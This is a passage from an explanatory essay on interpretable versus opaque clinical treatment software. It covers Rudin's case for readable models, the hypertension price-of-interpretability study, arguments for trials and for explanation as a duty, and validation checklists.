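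A policy tree doesn't need this kind of test, as long as the hospital's software really runs the tree, because the tree's splits are the rule that produces the recommendation. Changing the day Dev arrives never affects the recommendation, since the tree has no split on arrival day. But if a developer adds a language model to reword the tree's advice in a friendlier way, the new wording needs testing. The model might write that Dev should have the drug because he is frail, when the tree has no information about frailty.

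A doctor may find a language model's explanation more satisfying than the path through the tree, because the path doesn't explain why the age cut-off is 80. The algorithm chose 80 because that split gave the best average estimated outcome. A language model can supply a medical reason, perhaps about how older hearts cope with anaesthesia, but even if that reason is medically sound, it played no part in the algorithm's choice.

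## Proposals to require readable models, trials or both

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation, so it isn't clear that regulators should ask developers for explanations. Some researchers would instead require models that people can read, and others would require evidence that the software works. A third view is that hospitals owe patients and doctors an explanation even if it doesn't improve treatment.

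### Requiring readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model. If it were, it could replace the model.
2. When a mistake could do serious harm, people shouldn't rely on an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because they can't tell when it is wrong.
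3. If the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure, readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.
4. Developers should therefore use a readable model for high-stakes decisions whenever one performs as well.

An explanation can even match all of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

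Rudin supports the third premise with a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but readable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. The readable pneumonia model, which slightly outperformed random forests, is another example.

Rudin suggests two possible rules. One would ban an opaque model for certain decisions if an equally good readable model exists. The other would only make developers of opaque models report how well readable ones perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone deploying an opaque model must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. This is hard to prove, because a developer who fails to find a good tree may not have looked hard enough. For small rules, though, some algorithms can settle the matter.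 One called CORELS finds the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is exact, so no other list built from the same conditions scores better.

A treatment policy's errors can't be counted because the right treatments aren't known, so a developer would have to compare estimated outcomes, which can make an opaque policy look better on weak evidence. The neural network for sepsis that Matsson and colleagues tested had an excellent estimated value, but the estimate rested on an effective sample size of 1.7. If a rule allowed opaque models when they perform better, a developer could use an estimate like that to avoid having to use a readable one. A supporter of Rudin could reply that regulators should accept an opaque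 policy's claimed advantage only if a trial confirms it.

Even then, the readable policy might not help patients. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works, and the splenic trees are completely readable in that sense.

### The price of interpretability

Rudin's evidence that readability costs little comes from prediction. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2022) estimated a similar cost for treatment in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*. Using survey data that represent 66.5 million Americans aged 40 to 60, they simulated ten years of treatment with up to five blood-pressure drugs. They define

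price of interpretability = value of the best policy − value of the best interpretable policy.

They measure value in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

The best unrestricted policy sometimes gave advice that doctors would find strange. It recommended one drug for a 45-year-old with mildly raised blood pressure, but none if the same patient had already had a heart attack or stroke. In the simulation, the drug's side effects outweighed its remaining benefit for patients with that history.

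The interpretable policies could never reduce treatment as a patient's health got worse. With this restriction, patients lost 15.55 QALYs per 100,000 people, or about 80 minutes of healthy life each. With a looser version, which restricted the number of drugs but not the choice among them, they lost 15.38. Under current guidelines, they lost 3,262, or about 12 days each.

These results support Rudin less than the title suggests. The journal version of *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability* explains that "interpretable" there doesn't mean inherently explainable or transparent. The policies choose among 196 drug combinations according to the patient's characteristics, and a policy could meet the restriction but be far too complicated to read. The restriction makes the advice more plausible to doctors, so the study mostly measures how much is lost by requiring plausible advice.

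The loss from the restriction also depends on patients' starting health. In the main analysis, everyone started without heart disease, so the restriction mattered only for those who later had a heart attack or stroke. When Garcia and colleagues spread the starting patients evenly across health states, the loss rose to about 129 QALYs per 100,000 patients, or roughly 11 hours each. That is still small, but all these figures come from a simulation that used the same assumptions to choose the policies and to score them.

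Using a policy tree also means accepting worse predicted outcomes in exchange for readability. For the four invented heart-valve patients, the readable rule added one point of predicted risk.

With real data, errors in the estimated risks can exaggerate how much worse a simple policy performs than a complex one. Suppose two treatments both carry a 10% risk of death for every patient, but each estimate is two percentage points too high or too low, at random. A policy that picks the treatment with the lower estimate for each patient has an average estimated risk of 9%, because at least one of the two estimates is too low for three patients in four. Giving everyone the same treatment has an estimated risk of 10%. The simple policy appears one point worse, but the true risk is 10% under both. Scoring both policies on estimates independent of those used to choose treatments would remove this bias.

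### Requiring evidence of benefit

The case for putting validation first starts from the history of medicine:

1. Doctors often use treatments that work before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked.
2. Plausible theories have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
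3. Careful testing can show whether a treatment works, whatever the explanation.
4. Regulators should therefore require good evidence of safety and effectiveness, and should not make explainability a strict condition.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that regulators should examine how medical software performs in the hands of its intended users, and should rely more on clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They compare the software to a drug that a doctor prescribes without knowing the details of its trials, because she trusts the people who reviewed them.

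Babic and colleagues mainly criticize post hoc explanations, which they think produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Rudin shares this criticism, but unlike her, they would keep opaque models where these are more accurate, as with medical images or genetic sequences. They accept that complex models may have little advantage on structured data with meaningful variables. The heart-valve and splenic trees use such data, so both sides could agree to use a readable model there and test it.

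According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the related argument in 2021 that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not judge its output for one patient. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems.

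Cinà and colleagues object to treating explanation and validation as alternatives, since every model should be thoroughly evaluated by default. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, so developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. They also think the comparison with drugs is misleading. Treatment software may be more like a radiography machine, which only specialists are allowed to operate because its users need to know how it can fail.

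How much it helps to discard models early depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate policies would help patients, and clinicians who read them reject 60% of the others but also 10% of the helpful ones. Fifty policies pass, of which 18 are helpful. A trial of a policy that passed would then have a 36% chance of testing a helpful one, up from 20% without the review. This would save trial funders a lot of money, but nearly two-thirds of the policies that clinicians approved would still not help.

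### Explanation as a duty

Some people think that hospitals owe patients and clinicians an explanation whether or not it improves decisions. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* treats explainability partly as a legal, medical and patient issue. One version of the argument is:

1. Patients are entitled to agree to a treatment or refuse it, and to challenge a decision about their care. Clinicians have to answer for the treatment they give.
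2. Neither can do this properly without knowing why the software made its recommendation.
3. Hospitals should therefore be able to give the reasons, even if giving them doesn't improve patients' health.

The second premise is open to doubt for consent. Dev can follow his path through the three-leaf tree, but he would probably rather decide whether to accept the drug by knowing his chances of survival with each treatment, which the tree doesn't give him. Patients also consent to surgery without knowing exactly how the surgeon reached her opinion.

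The premise is stronger for contesting a decision, because a patient who knows which facts the software used can point out any that are wrong. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of being entered incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain an error. For a tree that needs only Dev's age and blood pressure, the figure is about 2%, and Dev can check both facts himself.

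Babic and colleagues also accept a duty of this kind when software allocates scarce resources. They would prefer a readable model for deciding which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the patients who miss out should be able to see that the procedure was fair. The same reasoning might apply if Carla and another patient both needed the only free operating theatre.

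It is less clear that a post hoc explanation could fulfil the duty. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions and can make clinicians and software more accurate together. But a doctor who relays an unfaithful explanation may give the patient a false reason for the treatment.

The duty may also depend on who makes the decision. Blackman's 2025 review of arguments on both sides finds a compelling case against opaque software that acts on its own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who has independent grounds for a treatment can explain them to the patient, but one who defers to the software has no other reasons to give.

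### From old records to a randomised trial

A requirement for evidence could begin with patient records. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of checks and applies them to hospital patients with heart failure whose kidneys have begun to fail. Doctors have no clear guideline for deciding whether to reduce these patients' diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid.

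The team watched the doctors at work and asked what influenced their choices. Every factor the doctors mentioned was in the hospital's records. Asking doctors how they choose treatments is a better use of clinical knowledge than asking whether a split looks sensible, because doctors know a lot about their own reasons. They may not be aware of every reason, so hidden confounding remains possible.

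Gutman and colleagues also withhold advice where doctors nearly always choose the same treatment, because there is little to compare it with. This left 461 of the 530 test hospital stays. They recommend doing the same when the estimated effect could be either a benefit or a harm after allowing for some hidden confounding.

To check their scoring methods, the researchers invented outcomes for the real patients, so they knew every policy's true score. Lower scores were better, and the best possible policy scored −0.524. One policy's true score was −0.339, but weighting patients by their chance of treatment gave it −0.795, better than the best possible score. The doubly robust estimate was much closer, at −0.372.

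The next stage is to run the software silently, with its advice hidden from clinicians, as planned for the AI Clinician. This shows whether the inputs arrive in time and how often its advice differs from doctors' decisions.

Suppose doctors and the software agree on how to treat 800 of 1,000 patients, and 10% of those 800 die, compared with 20% of the other 200. As with the AI Clinician, the death rate may be lower only because doctors and software agree on the easier cases, but the comparison does show where a trial would be most informative.

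If the software's treatment would reduce mortality among the 200 from 20% to 15%, a trial that enrolled everyone would have to detect a fall from 12% to 11%. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that fall requires about 16,000 patients per group. A trial that randomised only patients for whom the doctor and the software disagreed would need about 900 per group. Investigators would have to screen about 9,000 patients to find enough of them, and each doctor would have to record a plan before seeing the software's recommendation.

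That trial would compare the software's treatment with the doctor's. Babic and colleagues want the software tested with the people who would use it, which would mean randomising whether the doctor sees the advice. If doctors followed the advice half the time, mortality would fall only to 17.5%, and the trial would need about 3,800 patients per group. It might need even more, because doctors who have seen the advice may start to treat other patients differently. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this but would also require more patients. Adding a third group, whose doctors see the policy tree as well as the advice, would test whether readability itself helps patients.

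### Checklists for developers and hospitals

The fourteen items in CLIX-M, a checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, concern the explanation more than the treatment. The last column of the table matches each item to the four questions: whether clinicians understand the rule, whether it is the rule in use, whether it agrees with clinical knowledge, and whether patients benefit.

| CLIX-M item | What developers report | Question it helps to answer |
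|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the explanation is for | None directly |
| 2. Domain relevance | Ratings of whether the factors shown matter for the task | Agreement |
| 3. Coherence | Ratings of how well it fits medical knowledge | Agreement |
| 4. Actionability | Ratings of whether clinicians can act on it | Understanding, in part |
| 5. Correctness | How often it matches a known truth | Rule in use, or agreement |
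| 6. Confidence | How much it changes with resampling or retraining | Rule in use, in part |
| 7. Consistency | Whether different methods give similar explanations | Rule in use, in part |
| 8. Robustness | How they combined several methods, if they did | Rule in use, in part |
| 9. Causal validity | Whether it captures causes | Benefit, in part |
| 10. Narrative reasoning | How it relates to the patient's course over time | Understanding and agreement |
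| 11. Bias and fairness | What it reveals about unfair treatment of groups | Benefit, as a warning |
| 12. Troubleshooting | How the main variables differ between right and wrong outputs | Benefit, as a warning |
| 13. Interpretation | The main findings, compared with earlier research | Depends on the findings |
| 14. Limitations | What the explanation cannot support | Benefit, as a warning |

The correctness item can be misleading. For medical images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring how much the highlighted areas overlap with areas known to be relevant. If a model relies on the wrong area, a faithful explanation will score badly. Troubleshooting is hard to apply to a treatment policy because it needs known errors.

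The confidence item is useful for a policy tree because it would prompt developers to report how much the splits change when they refit the tree on resampled patients.

No item covers whether patients did better, though Brankovic and colleagues designed the list for explanations and call it provisional. The checks that Gutman and colleagues recommend are more relevant to patient outcomes. Each check listed below would have revealed a problem in an earlier example.

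| Check on the evidence for benefit | Problem it would have flagged |
|---|---|
| Does the software use only facts known when the doctor decides? | The splenic tree's question about transfusion within an hour |
| Does it choose among only a few treatments? | The AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations |
| Do doctors treat similar patients differently? | The 237 AI Clinician states where doctors rarely chose the recommended doses |
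| Is the outcome clinically meaningful? | The blood-pressure goal that could rank an early death above a recovery |
| Does it withhold advice when evidence is thin? | The splenic leaf with 21 embolised patients out of 273 |
| Does it beat giving everyone the same treatment, on new patients? | The sepsis tree with an estimated mortality of 37.89%, against 37.01% for one fixed strategy |
| How do patients whose care matched the advice differ from the rest? | The sepsis patients who matched the advice and were probably healthier |

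A policy could pass all seven checks and still fail in a trial because of hidden confounding.
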